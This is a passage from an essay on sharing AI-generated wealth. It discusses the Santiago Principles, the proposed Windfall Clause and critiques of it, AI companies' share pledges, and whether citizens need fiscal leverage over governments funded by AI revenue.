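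Public accounts at least let people see whether politicians are following the rules. The best-known model is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary standards that sovereign wealth funds agreed on in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund. Funds that adopt them promise to publish their purpose and withdrawal rules, have their accounts audited each year, and keep their managers independent from the government that owns the money.

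The Santiago Principles for sovereign wealth funds were mainly a response to fears in the United States and Europe that foreign governments would use their funds to gain political influence. The funds of Kuwait, Qatar and Abu Dhabi helped draw them up, although people there can't vote their rulers out. Good accounts help a parliament that can already block withdrawals, but they don't give it that power.

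### Promises by AI companies

AI companies could also promise to share their profits without waiting for governments to act. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose a binding contract under which a company would donate part of its profits if they became extraordinarily large. The money would go to an independent body that spends it for humanity's benefit. They give these rates as an illustration:

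| Company's profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this range that it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

With world output at roughly $120 trillion, a company would start to owe money once its profit passed $120 billion, and would owe 20% of any profit above $1.2 trillion. A company that made $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion. That is just over a tenth of its profit, or around $30 for each person alive. Nvidia would owe almost nothing at its current profit.

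O'Keefe and colleagues think companies might sign because the clause would please employees and customers and cost nothing unless profits became enormous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models competition between AI developers and finds that joining would benefit companies in a wide range of scenarios.

A company that did make such profits would have a strong reason to escape the contract. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argues that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to avoid paying. That figure is too high for the rates in the table. The company would owe about $2 trillion at today's world output, which would still justify heavy legal spending. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student, argues that English courts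 might not award adequate damages if a company broke its promise.

AABoyles (2020), in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether any major AI company would commit to a windfall clause by 2025, and none did. The idea of such a clause also led to the Windfall Trust, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, linked to a possible fund in which everyone on earth would have a share. The trust has since turned towards helping governments, and its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a catalogue of policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI.

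Other promises by AI companies have had mixed results. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, which O'Keefe and colleagues cited as a similar model, but the company removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. The non-profit that controls OpenAI kept a large shareholding, and in March 2026 it pledged $1 billion of grants over the following year (Beaty 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*).

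In July OpenAI suggested that every leading American developer give up 5% of its shares. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said at the time that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake*. In October Anthropic announced its own fund, which would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) reports that the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a baseline. At Anthropic's reported valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion to $100 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American $11 to $15 a year.

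Giving shares now is more credible than promising money later, because the company can't easily take them back. But even a generous gift gives citizens no fiscal leverage, because they can't withhold it and usually can't vote on how the recipients spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments might be less likely to tax a company heavily if it signs the clause. If so, a private body would decide how to spend money that elected legislators could otherwise have controlled.

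### Does fiscal leverage matter if elections work?

Some people would say that a democracy doesn't need most of these arrangements. Trammell and Ho point out that nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labour has little market value, especially the elderly. Pensioners keep their benefits because they vote and because other people think they deserve support. Citizens who lost their jobs to AI would also have the vote, and there would be many more of them than there are pensioners.

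Fiscal leverage is also unequal. If paying tax earns people influence, the highest earners presumably have far more of it than nurses. Many countries once allowed only taxpayers or property owners to vote, and reformers spent more than a century separating political rights from payment. The United States banned poll taxes in federal elections only in 1964. A supporter of democracy could reasonably welcome the end of high earners' advantage and want the AI money spent on hospitals.

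Citizens may need leverage most when a government tries to avoid elections. In March 1920, soldiers and right-wing politicians seized Berlin and drove out Germany's elected government. Millions of workers went on strike, civil servants refused to cooperate, and the coup collapsed within days. Citizens who couldn't have voted the plotters out could still keep them from running the country. AI that replaced those workers and officials would remove that protection, and a government funded by AI revenue wouldn't need their taxes either.

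Pensioners are also a weaker precedent than they seem, because they live in countries where most adults still work and governments depend on the taxes of pensioners' children and neighbours. Trammell and Ho describe the argument that industrialisation helped democracy spread by making educated, urban workers valuable and easier to organise. If that is right, people's political rights could weaken when their work lost its value, even if elections continued for some time.

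No country has yet tested this, because every democracy so far has needed most of its people to work. Protecting leverage that citizens turned out not to need would waste some money, but giving up leverage they did need might leave them no peaceful way to get it back. That is a good reason to establish cheap protections early, such as a constitutional right to a share of AI revenue, but a weaker reason to keep collecting heavy taxes the government doesn't need.
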